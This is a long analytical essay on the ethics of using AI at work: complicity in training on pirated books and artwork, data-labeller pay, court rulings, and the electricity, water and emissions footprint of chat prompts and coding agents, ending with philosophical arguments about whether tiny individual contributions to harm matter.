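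The formula is only a rough guide. Its second half leaves out B, so unless S already reflects how bad the purpose is, sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much blame as sharing a murderer's. But the formula rightly uses the badness of the wrong instead of the guilt of the main wrongdoer. In one of the book's examples, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim has done the worse thing, but he acted under duress, so Sam is more to blame. Similarly, AI company executives who sincerely believed they were allowed to take the books may have a partial excuse, but it would not excuse a customer who knew better.

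The three accounts disagree most clearly about people with marginal roles in a project. One example is an engineer who eagerly writes a program to collect pirated books. The program crashes before it collects any, and colleagues get the books another way. Kutz would hold the engineer accountable for the whole collection. On Gardner's view, the engineer only attempted to help. Lepora and Goodin could still blame the engineer, mainly for sharing the purpose. Another example is the law firm with 5,000 subscriptions, whose partners know how the company gets its books and disapprove. Kutz's principle hardly applies to them, because they have not joined in anything. On Gardner's view, they may be accomplices if their money helped the company take more books. Lepora and Goodin would blame them in proportion to their contribution.

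Philosophers also disagree about whether a justified contribution can be complicit. Gardner leans towards settling at least some questions of justification before calling anyone an accomplice, so a customer with a good enough reason might not be one. Lepora and Goodin hold that an act can be complicit and still be right overall. Aid agencies faced this problem after the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when the food they brought to refugee camps also fed the killers who controlled the camps. Lepora and Goodin's view seems to describe such cases better, because an agency that was right to stay still had a reason to keep looking for a way to feed the refugees without feeding the killers.

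### Harm that is over and harm that continues

Nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already complete. A person who uses a model trained on stolen books may benefit from the theft, but cannot have helped with it. Gardner sets aside such cases, like that of a multinational company that profits from cheap infrastructure built by slaves, and says it can be misleading to think of them as complicity. Lepora and Goodin likewise exclude acts that could have had no effect on the wrong, though they note that such acts might be blameworthy for other reasons.

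*Benefiting from the Wrongdoing of Others* (Goodin and Barry, 2014) asks what people owe when they benefit from a wrong committed entirely by someone else. The answer is fairly simple if they can return what they received to its rightful owner, as when someone who inherits a stolen painting should give it back. But a consultant cannot return a few saved hours to the thousands of writers whose books were used to train a model, and it is unclear how much each writer would be due.

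Some philosophers think that benefiting from a wrong can create a duty to repair the damage, even for someone who never chose the benefit. In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens accept a narrower view, that innocent beneficiaries owe the victims something special if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains the wrongful harm. For example, an heir who keeps a stolen painting prolongs the owner's loss. A consultant who summarises a budget with a chatbot does not seem to prolong any novelist's loss. A publisher who stops hiring an illustrator because a generator can imitate the illustrator's pictures is more like the heir, if training the generator on those pictures was wrong.

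### The Pernkopf atlas

Surgeons have had to decide whether to benefit from a much worse wrong by using Eduard Pernkopf's anatomy atlas. Pernkopf, who directed the anatomy institute in Vienna, was a committed Nazi. As dean of medicine from 1938, he oversaw the dismissal of 157 of the faculty's 197 members. Some of the atlas's illustrators worked swastikas or SS lightning bolts into their signatures. A University of Vienna inquiry found that the institute had received the bodies of at least 1,377 executed prisoners. Of the atlas's 791 illustrations, 41 definitely show executed people, and the origin of about 350 remains unclear. According to STAT (2019), investigators found no evidence that any of the bodies came from concentration camps and concluded that many were people executed in Vienna for resisting the Nazis. The publisher stopped printing the atlas in 1994, but used copies still circulate.

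Susan Mackinnon, a nerve surgeon at Washington University in St. Louis, has consulted the atlas during an operation, when she had no time to search the journals for an equally good drawing. St. Louis Jewish Light's *Squaring an anatomy atlas’ Nazi history with its potential to heal* reports that she tells all her clinic patients about its history and gets their consent before showing it to them.

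Mackinnon and her colleagues also surveyed nerve surgeons and received 182 responses (Yee, Coombs and colleagues, 2019, *Nerve Surgeons' Assessment of the Role of Eduard Pernkopf's Atlas*). Of the respondents, 59% knew of the atlas and 13% were using it at the time. After reading about its history, 69% were comfortable with using it, 15% were uncomfortable and 17% were undecided. The researchers proposed four conditions for its use: an account of the atlas's history, approval by bioethicists, approval by a rabbinical court, and a memorial to the victims. Of the undecided surgeons, 93% said they would use the atlas under these conditions, as did 59% of the uncomfortable ones. Among the 20 respondents of Jewish descent, the share who were comfortable rose from 40% to 75%, and the other 25% still objected.

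Those who were comfortable after reading the conditions also compared six pairs of plates from Pernkopf's atlas and Netter's, which respondents used most. Depending on the pair, 66% to 82% found Pernkopf's plate more useful for surgery. These surgeons were probably more favourable to the atlas than nerve surgeons in general. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from a video teaching platform that Mackinnon and Yee had co-founded, whose videos drew heavily on the atlas. In any case, surgeons' willingness to use the atlas does not settle whether they should.

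Mackinnon and Yee had also asked for religious advice. Rabbi Joseph Polak, a survivor of two concentration camps, answered in the Vienna Protocol, published in *How to Deal with Holocaust Era Human Remains* (Seidelman, Elbaum and Hildebrandt, 2017). Jewish law forbids people to benefit from the dead, and Polak thought this prohibition would normally cover the drawings. But saving a life overrides it, so most authorities would allow a surgeon to use the atlas to help save lives, and some would also allow it for teaching medicine. In every permitted case, Polak wanted users to tell everyone exactly what the drawings are, so that the dead receive at least some of the dignity due to them.

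In the BBC's *Eduard Pernkopf*, the bioethicist Jonathan Ives says that using the atlas implies "we are somehow complicit". None of the three accounts supports this if complicity means sharing responsibility for the executions. Mackinnon took no part in them, and nothing she does now can have contributed to them. Someone who buys a used copy does not pay the publisher. Polak's conditions make more sense as duties to the victims, which a surgeon could violate by hiding where the drawings came from. Ives also points out that if everyone stopped using the atlas, it could no longer remind people of what happened.

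Permission to use the atlas also depends on how much patients need it. According to the Biblical Recorder, researchers are producing a new series of atlases from bodies that people willed to the project. They published volumes on the heart in 2022 and 2024 and are working on the nervous system. If the new drawings of nerves are as good as Pernkopf's, surgeons will no longer be able to say they need his to save a patient.

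This precedent offers chatbot users only limited reassurance. Taking books without permission is a far smaller wrong than execution, so benefiting from it should need less justification. But AI companies still collect fees and train new models, while Pernkopf's institute no longer buys bodies. Most drafting also doesn't help save lives.

### Is training on other people's work theft?

Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, defends artists who say that image generators steal from them. Developers trained the best-known generators on pictures and captions that software had collected from the web. One widely used collection, LAION-5B, has nearly five billion pairs. No artist lost an original picture, and generators only occasionally reproduce a training image, so Goetze does not rest the case on ordinary theft or on plagiarism. The charge is theft of labour, and it follows the 17th-century philosopher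 John Locke:

1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. An artist mixes that labour with materials that are free for everyone to use, such as ideas, techniques and works in the public domain, and so comes to own the resulting picture.
3. Using what somebody owns without the consent they are due is a kind of theft, even if they still have the original.
4. Developers used billions of pictures without asking the artists.
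5. So developers stole the artists' labour.

Goetze compares the developer to someone who steals a farmer's grain and bakes a cake with it. The baker worked too, but had no right to the grain.

The obvious objection is that human artists also learn by studying other people's pictures, usually without asking. Unless that makes most art theft, it is hard to see what the developers did wrong.

Goetze's main reply is that consent depends on what people expect when they share something. Artists who post their work expect other artists to learn from it, and generally welcome this. Until recently, they had no idea that companies were collecting the same pictures to build generators. Since no accepted practice covered that use, the companies needed explicit permission. This argument is persuasive for pictures posted before about 2022, but less clearly so for later ones, because an artist who posts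 today knows that a company may train on the work. Still, artists can know about that risk without agreeing to it, and many cannot find clients without posting their work.

A second reply is that a generator draws on vastly more pictures than any person could study and produces new ones much faster, which takes income from artists and benefits large companies. Goetze thinks this would be unjust even if the companies paid royalties. That may well be true, but the injustice would not be theft, since a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could put just as many illustrators out of work. Goetze accepts in a footnote that one type of image generator would avoid the ethical faults at issue if its developers used a smaller collection of public-domain or permitted pictures. This concession fits the argument about consent much better than the argument about jobs.

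The philosopher James McIntyre tries to answer the same objection by comparing websites to art galleries. A gallery may let visitors look at the paintings but forbid photography, and a website may admit human readers but forbid programs that collect training data. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, a commentary in *Philosophy & Technology*, objects that this protects website owners, who are often not the creators of the work on their sites. Meta, for example, trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007. Users in many countries have no practical way to opt out, and few artists have enough influence to negotiate with the company.

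Bozenhard suggests relying instead on what he calls inspirational responsibility, the idea that people answer for how they use other people's work. We can praise James Joyce for what he made of Homer's *Odyssey* and blame a plagiarist, but we cannot sensibly praise or blame a model. Bozenhard thinks that creative life depends on this kind of responsibility, and that it could therefore justify restrictions on AI training that would not apply to human learning. This is a difference between people and models, but it is not obvious why it should give artists a right to stop the training. The people who chose the training data can answer for that choice. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread among too many people, and he leaves open what kind of property right could follow from the idea.

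Inspirational responsibility is easier to apply to users than to models. A designer who generates pictures in a living illustrator's style and sells them to the illustrator's clients has chosen how to use another person's work. We can ask the designer to defend that choice, as we could if the designer had imitated the style by hand. A consultant who asks a chatbot to shorten a paragraph has made no comparable choice about any particular writer.

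### What the courts have decided

American courts have mostly considered AI training under fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on several authors' lawsuit against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. He held that training its models on books was fair use, but he rejected that defence for the more than seven million pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library. Later that year Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement covers past conduct and does not license future training.

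Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in favour of Meta, because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. He added that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. European courts have also differed. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs used in training. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised. Higher courts can overturn all of these decisions, which concerned developers, not customers.

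Legality does not settle the moral question, and Goetze's argument is explicitly about ethics, not current law. But Alsup's ruling separates two complaints that people often treat as one. Someone can reject Goetze's whole argument about learning and still think a company should not build a library from pirated books. The Anthropic settlement also makes it harder to accuse Claude's users of benefiting from uncompensated piracy, at least where the books' authors receive their money. It will not satisfy someone who thinks authors had a right to refuse, because it pays them for copying that was done without asking them.

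### The people who label the data

Developers also pay people to label data, for example by marking violent passages so that a filter can learn to recognise them, or by judging which of two answers is better. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya, hired through the outsourcing company Sama, to label descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and suicide. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The four workers whom *Time* interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama disputed parts of this account. It said that workers earned $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs.

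More recent reports show a wide range of pay. The *Guardian* reported in September 2025 that American workers who rated the answers of Google's AI for a contractor started at $16 an hour, or $21 for those with more specialised knowledge. Some complained of shrinking deadlines and disturbing material that nobody had warned them about. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train AI, said the same year that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. Not everyone who does this work is badly paid, but the people with the least bargaining power have often had the worst tasks.

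This charge applies more readily to users than the charge about past training data, because the work continues and customers help pay for it. Leaving would not necessarily help the workers, since a company that lost its customers might end the contracts. In May 2023 more than 150 data workers and content moderators voted in Nairobi to form a union, which suggests that they wanted better conditions rather than an end to the work. An employer who could easily pay a decent wage and provide counselling wrongs its workers by refusing to, even if they have no better offer, and customers' money supports that employer. A government department or a large firm can ask for labour standards in its contract, so it bears more responsibility than a consultant who accepts the standard terms.

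DataEthics.eu's *We Are All Complicit In Digital Theft of Copyright* concedes that blaming users is in many ways unfair, but still calls them complicit. That judgment is too hasty for someone who occasionally uses a free chatbot because an employer requires it, since their contribution is tiny and only partly voluntary. A department that pays for thousands of accounts, knows how the vendor treats writers and data workers, and never raises the matter deserves more blame. A designer who uses a generator to take over an illustrator's clients may deserve even more, because the designer is helping to cause a loss to an identifiable person.

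### Open and locally run models

Some developers publish their models' numerical weights, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer. A consultant who does this pays the developer no fee and sends it no conversations to train on, which removes the most direct ways a user might contribute to future scraping or underpaid labelling. The consultant may still contribute a little by making the model more popular, especially by building a product on it or recommending it to clients.

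Running a model locally does not undo past wrongs. A downloaded model may have been trained on the same pirated books as a commercial one, and developers who publish their weights often do not publish their training data. If benefiting from those books is wrong, it is still wrong when the model runs on a laptop. Running the model locally also does not excuse the designer who imitates the illustrator, because the illustrator loses clients either way.

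Changing the training data makes more of a difference. DataEthics.eu points to Fairly Trained, which identifies models whose developers have respected copyright, and to Adobe's image generator Firefly, whose training material Adobe mostly had permission to use. In 2025 the research group EleutherAI and its partners released two small language models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as models of the same size that Meta released in 2023. They are far behind the best current chatbots but may be good enough for simple jobs such as tidying up a paragraph. A consultant who used one would have a good answer to the charge about training data, but would still have to ask who labelled any data used to refine it and what those people earned.

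## How large is the environmental footprint of using AI at work?

Running an AI model uses electricity and water, even if the model was trained entirely on licensed text. This use is easier to measure than most other upstream harms, but published carbon figures for a single chatbot request differ by a factor of more than 100. Much of the difference comes from what researchers count and how they divide the total among users.

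### What there is to count

The most obvious part of the footprint is the electricity that data centres use to answer requests. It powers specialised AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and cooling. Training models also uses electricity. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on final training runs. Making the chips, servers and buildings causes further emissions.

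Many data centres evaporate water to carry away heat, and chip factories need large amounts of very pure water. Coal, gas and nuclear power stations also consume water for cooling, but wind and solar power need almost none. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026) notes that generating a data centre's electricity can use more water than cooling its computers. Switching from water to air cooling saves water on site but usually takes more electricity, which may increase water use at a power station.

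### Average and marginal footprints

Researchers calculate the average footprint of an AI request by dividing a service's total emissions by its number of requests. The marginal footprint is the extra emissions from one more request. The average includes a share of the emissions from idle machines and sometimes from training, which one more request doesn't change. But if demand stays high, companies build more data centres and train more models, so a lasting habit has a larger marginal footprint per request than a single question does.

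The same distinction applies to electricity. Suppose a region gets half its power from nuclear plants, with almost no emissions, and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average is 200 grams. But if the nuclear plants already run at full output, the gas plants supply any extra demand, at 400 grams. Over several years, the marginal rate depends on which new plants get built. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, suggests that this long-run rate may in theory suit large and growing demand better, but adds that people rarely use it and disagree about how to calculate it. A marginal figure would be ideal for deciding whether to use AI, but almost all published figures are averages, partly because outsiders don't know where or when a request runs.

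Companies can also choose between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Location-based accounting uses the mix of power plants on the local grid. Market-based accounting gives a company credit for the clean power it has contracted to buy. Google's data centres averaged 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024 by the location-based method and 94 by the market-based method.

Market-based accounting has some merit because long-term contracts can help finance new wind and solar farms. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, a research summary from the International Energy Agency. But a data centre running at night may draw on gas plants even if its owner has bought enough solar power to match its annual use. The Watershed paper sensibly recommends reporting both figures.

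### A typical chat prompt

The most detailed company figures come from Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. They measured the power drawn by the machines that run Google's Gemini assistant and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about what a television uses in nine seconds. AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, other processors and memory for 0.06, and idle machines and building overheads for 0.02 each. The prompt also used 0.26 millilitres of cooling water and caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide, about a third of which came from making the hardware.

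These figures leave out training, external networks and users' own devices. They are also market-based. At the local-grid rate of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, the prompt's emissions would be about 0.09 grams, three times the market-based figure.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives much higher figures: 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token reply from the company's chatbot. That is perhaps a page of text, since a token is often a short word or part of a longer one. Mistral used location-based accounting, and counting Google's emissions the same way reduces the gap from a factor of 38 to about 12. Mistral also counted impacts further up the supply chain, whereas Google's water figure covers only cooling at its data centres. The reply may have been longer than Gemini's median answer, and the two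 companies use different hardware. Mistral calls its study a first approximation and says it had to estimate the impact of making the chips.

Mistral also reported that, after 18 months of use, the model had caused total emissions equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that training and use made up 85.5% of the emissions.

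Other estimates of electricity use are close to Google's. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculated a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query for large models. They work at Microsoft, which sells AI services. Ostrovsky's July 2026 estimate of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

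### The five-gram estimate

Kellogg Insight's *Should I Feel Guilty about Using AI?* (2025), an article from Northwestern University's business school, puts a standard AI query at about five grams of carbon dioxide, more than 160 times Google's figure. Market-based accounting explains only a small part of the difference. At the local grid's 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, a query would have to use about 14.5 watt-hours to emit five grams, or 60 times what Google measured.

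Old data does not fully explain the gap either. A widely cited 2023 estimate put a ChatGPT prompt at around 3 watt-hours, or about one gram of emissions. Some long requests to the most energy-hungry models might well exceed five grams, but the article is about ordinary questions, and it gives no source or method for its figure.

Two of the article's comparisons also look wrong. It says streaming an hour of video emits 300 times as much as a query, which would be 1.5 kilograms. Willison (2026) cites an International Energy Agency analyst's estimate that an hour of Netflix uses 0.12 to 0.24 kilowatt-hours, which would emit at most about 83 grams at the same grid rate. The article also says a 20-mile round-trip commute can emit as much as five tons a year, but 220 such trips would emit 1.76 tonnes at about 400 grams a mile, the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure for a typical car. The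 article's main conclusion, that occasional chatbot use is a small part of a person's emissions, would be stronger with Google's figure.

### Reasoning, video and coding agents

Much professional work with AI now takes more energy than a short chat. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps before they answer. Oviedo and colleagues estimated that a request 15 times as long as usual takes 3.91 watt-hours, 13 times their median. The Watershed paper cites benchmark tests in which reasoning models used about 30 times as much energy on average as standard ones. For video, *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data and artificial intelligence* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of about 115 watt-hours for a six-second clip, enough to charge a laptop twice or answer about 480 median Gemini prompts.

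Coding agents are harder to assess, because companies have published few direct measurements. An agent that fixes a bug may read files, edit them and run tests over dozens of steps. At each step, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far. The company stores some results from processing the earlier text, so reusing that text takes less energy than processing it the first time, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less. Users can count the tokens exactly from their own logs, but they have to estimate the energy.

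In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in Skeptical Science in August 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the energy used by eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts set off more than 14,000 calls to the model. About 96% of the tokens were stored text that the model was reusing. Hausfather assumed that each of these took a tenth as much energy as a new token, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the price. His estimate was about 170 kilowatt-hours in total, or 3.0 a day, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9 a day.

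*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an estimate can depend on that kind of assumption. It covers ten weeks of one engineer's work with the same tool. A common method, which ignores the text going into the model, gave about 10 kilowatt-hours, or 0.19 per working day. The researchers' own method, which includes the energy needed to use stored text, gave about 250, or 4.9 per working day. Nobody has checked either method against metered energy for such long conversations, and the researchers say theirs probably lies towards the high end of the plausible range.

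Lighter users consume less electricity. Couch (2026) applied a similar method to his own logs in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, and Hunner (2026) gives the result as about 1.3 kilowatt-hours a day. Ruf, de Mailly Nesle and Detyniecki (2026) ran three models on real software bugs in *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI*. The two strongest used an estimated 29 and 42 watt-hours per task, counting only the energy used to generate their output. A much smaller model used 2.3 watt-hours but fixed only a quarter of the bugs.

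People who run a model on their own computer can measure its electricity use directly. *AgentStop* (2026) reports that a small coding agent used about 3 watt-hours, or 3% of a large laptop battery, on each task it failed. It failed more than 80% of the time, so the low figure per attempt is a little misleading.

### A year at work

A consultant who sends 50 ordinary prompts a day for 220 working days would send 11,000 prompts a year. At 0.24 watt-hours each, those prompts would use 2.64 kilowatt-hours. A colleague who uses a coding agent as heavily as Hausfather, at 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day, would use 660 kilowatt-hours over the same 220 days, or 250 times as much.

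The table converts electricity to emissions at 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, the US average that Hausfather used. It assumes a 50-watt laptop running for eight hours a day and a petrol car emitting 400 grams a mile. The flight figure is calculated from Hausfather's comparison and covers only direct carbon dioxide.

| Activity | Electricity per year | Emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 chat prompts each working day | 2.64 kWh | 0.9 kg |
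| Laptop used each working day | 88 kWh | 30 kg |
| Heavy use of a coding agent each working day | 660 kWh (260 to 1,300) | 225 kg (90 to 440) |
| One return flight, San Francisco to New York | | about 700 kg |
| 20-mile round-trip commute by car | | 1,760 kg |

The consultant's prompts emit about as much as driving two miles, and the consultant's laptop uses 33 times as much electricity as the prompts do. Including a share of training might double the figure for the prompts, but it would still be very small. The colleague's agent uses more than seven times as much electricity as a laptop and emits about a third as much as the flight. An office that uses figures for chat prompts to reassure programmers who run such agents is therefore understating their footprint.

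Heavy users can reduce the figure quite easily. Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that starting a new session for each task would have cut their engineer's energy use by up to about 60%, because the model would have had less old text to process. By their method, Anthropic's largest model in the study used about ten times as much energy as its smallest for the same text. Switching to a smaller model saves less energy if it fails and somebody has to run the task again.

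### Small shares and a large total

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from about 270 in 2020, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use*. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, while global electricity demand rose by 3%. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' use to double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and use by AI-focused data centres to triple.

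Even a vast number of chats would account for only a small fraction of this total. If ten million professionals each sent 50 prompts every working day, they would use about 0.026 terawatt-hours a year. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours, under 1% of what data centres use.

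Most of the total must therefore come from elsewhere. Data centres also stream video, store files and run business software. AI companies use electricity to train models and run experiments, and customers increasingly use video generators and agents. Ten million people working as the colleague does would need 6.6 terawatt-hours a year, 250 times as much as the same number of people sending chat prompts.

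A median also doesn't show how much energy the heaviest requests use. Oviedo and colleagues calculated that a billion queries a day would need 0.7 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.7 watt-hours per query, which is more than twice their median. If a tenth of those queries were long, the total would rise to 1.7 gigawatt-hours. So a person's chats can be a negligible part of their electricity use while the industry's demand grows quickly.

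Gains in efficiency have not stopped this growth. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and the International Energy Agency says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But when a service becomes cheaper to run, people often use more of it, which cancels some of the energy saving. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if total energy use ends up higher than before.

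Hausfather sees the Jevons paradox in AI, where greater efficiency leads to more total use. His eight weeks of coding would have taken about 950 kilowatt-hours on hardware from 2020, but few people would have run agents like that in 2020. It is hard to tell how much of the growth in use comes from efficiency, because models have also become much more useful and investors have paid for new data centres. A consultant can also cause a small rebound by switching to a more efficient model and then running five agents where one would do.

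### Effects near data centres

Global averages do not show the harm to people who live near data centres. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus 1 data centre, reportedly without pollution controls. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working with *Time* magazine, found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, then spiked in nearby neighbourhoods.

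More sites may follow this example, because developers often wait years for a grid connection. The Watershed paper reports that roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity would run on power generated on site, with gas supplying nearly three quarters of that power. Many such projects are at an early stage, according to the International Energy Agency, and some may never run.

The effect on electricity bills is less clear. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale prices in a group of mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose by 76% in the year to early 2026. An independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, while some industry observers blamed poor forecasts by the grid operator. Between 2020 and 2025, retail prices in states with many data centres often rose by less than the national average. New customers can lower everyone's bills by sharing the cost of existing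 power lines, but they can raise bills if the utility has to build new lines and charges everyone for them.

Water use also matters more in some places than others. Kellogg Insight cites estimates that a very large data centre needs five million gallons of water a day, and notes that companies plan to build many of them in dry parts of Texas and the Southwest. Evaporating that much water could strain a town's supply there but might matter little beside a large river in a wet region. Google says it will use air cooling at new data centres where water is scarce.

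### What companies leave out

Companies rarely publish where they process requests, so professionals usually cannot find out whether theirs run in Memphis or beside a hydroelectric dam. Google has given a figure for a median text prompt, but not for an image, a video or a long agent session. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain what this included. According to Hausfather, Anthropic had published no energy figures per prompt or per token as of August 2026.

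AI companies also don't disclose how many tokens a model will process before they retire it. Outsiders need that number to divide up the emissions from training. In the Watershed paper's example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, training makes up 32% to 56% of the footprint, depending on that number. The estimated total ranges from 3.2 to 13.4 tonnes, depending on whether the company works from its spending, its token counts or vendor figures.

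Missing information can lead people to overestimate AI's footprint as well as underestimate it. Oviedo and colleagues found that widely cited estimates overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times, mainly because outside researchers test models without the efficiencies of a large commercial service. Vendors could correct these errors by publishing better data. The Watershed paper advises business customers to ask first for the electricity used per token and the region where the vendor runs their requests.

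## Does one person's use matter if its effect is tiny?

In a year, a professional who sends 50 chatbot prompts every working day causes about as many emissions as a two-mile drive. The council's consultant might say that these emissions are no reason to avoid the chatbot, because the climate will be the same either way. Philosophers have debated this kind of defence for decades, mostly with examples about cars, chickens and votes.

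### The Sunday drive

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave a well-known version of it in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He imagines driving a gas-guzzling SUV on a Sunday afternoon, just for fun. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Greenhouse gases from a very large number of people together cause serious harm.
2. Global warming would be just as bad if he left the car at home.
3. So his drive does no harm.
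4. No other defensible moral principle forbids the drive.
5. So he has no moral obligation to stay at home.

This conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Sinnott-Armstrong accepts that it is morally better not to waste fuel, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed, according to *Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (=SA)*, a set of teaching notes on the paper. In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018), Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong later defended the conclusion against further objections, but only for people who emit reasonable amounts.

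If the argument works for the drive, it works even better for the consultant. Driving 25 miles in an ordinary car emits about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly eleven times as much as a year of prompts, and the prompts at least have some practical use.

Critics mostly attack the claim that warming would be just as bad without the drive. *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), a blog post replying to Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, uses the example of a quantity of gas large enough to cause some harm. If there is a smallest quantity that would have caused that harm, then the last molecule needed to reach it made a difference. It is therefore hard to accept both that the total does harm and that no part of it ever makes a difference, though this argument does not show whether Sinnott-Armstrong's own drive made one.

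### Many tiny harms

Derek Parfit discussed the problem earlier, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example about torture that Kagan (2011) simplifies in *Do I Make a Difference?* A thousand people each control one switch on a machine. Each switch raises the current too little for the victim to feel, but all the switches together cause terrible pain. Every torturer can say that the victim would have felt the same without them, but hardly anyone would accept this as a defence.

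Another of Parfit's examples is about helping. Nefsky (2023) calls it Drops of Water in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water, and ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. A cart will carry any donated water to the men, who will share it equally. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, and nobody can feel the difference a drop makes. Yet if everybody keeps their pint for this reason, the men go on suffering.

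Parfit made two main replies to people who say their own contribution doesn't matter. He thought an effect can be too small to notice and still be a harm or benefit, so someone who harms thousands of people imperceptibly may do a lot of harm in total. He also thought an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if no single act in the set harms anyone.

Kagan doubts that unnoticeable harms can explain the torture case, because a pain that feels no worse does not seem to be worse. This is less of a problem for emissions, which contribute to floods and heatwaves that damage houses and kill people. A flood can be a little deeper whether or not anyone notices.

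The reply about sets of acts is harder to apply, because it depends on which set we choose. If the set contains only the chat prompts of ten million professionals, it accounts for a tiny fraction of data centres' electricity use. If it contains all acts that cause emissions, the total harm is enormous, but the set also includes boiling a kettle. We still need to know how much one person should do, and how much they should give up to do it.

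### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan's own solution is to judge an act by its expected effect. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever 25 have sold. Each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order 25 more chickens, so on average it adds one. If the suffering of a factory-farmed chicken is worse than missing a chicken dinner, as Kagan believes, then people should not buy the chicken.

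Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on how many people buy chickens that day, not on who buys the 25th. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed at home. If exactly 50 people buy chickens, every one of them makes a difference, because the butcher would have ordered only one crate for 49. A customer who cannot predict the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is an exact multiple of 25.

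The same sum works for chatbots. Suppose every millionth request triggers a harm of size H. Someone who sends one request and knows nothing about the total has a one in a million chance of triggering the harm:

expected harm = (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × H = H ÷ 1,000,000

A million requests together cause H, so this is also the average harm per request. Suppose a company switches on a group of machines for every million requests, causing 90 kilograms of emissions each time. Each request then has an expected effect of 0.09 grams. The consultant, who sends 11,000 requests a year, has about a 1.1% chance of triggering the 90 kilograms, which is an expected effect of about one kilogram.

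Kagan's calculation uses each person's expected effect. He rejects sharing out blame equally, and borrows a rescue example from Parfit to show why. If five people save 25 lives together when four would have been enough, equal shares would credit each of them with five lives. The unneeded fifth person could then use those five lives to justify not saving somebody else who will otherwise die. In Kagan's calculation, a rescuer who knows that the other four are enough has no expected effect on the 25 and should help the other person.

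Kagan accepts the same implication for chickens. If a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, buying another would not increase the order, and Kagan's calculation would give no reason against it.

He also tries to show that the torture case works the same way. The victim feels no pain when all the switches are off and terrible pain when all are on. If the victim gave the same answer to "are you in pain?" after each switch as before it, the answer would still be "no" at the end. So at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, and each torturer risks being the one who flips it. His argument resembles the old puzzle about which grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, and not everyone thinks there has to be such a grain. Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, denies that every case of this kind has a sharp threshold.

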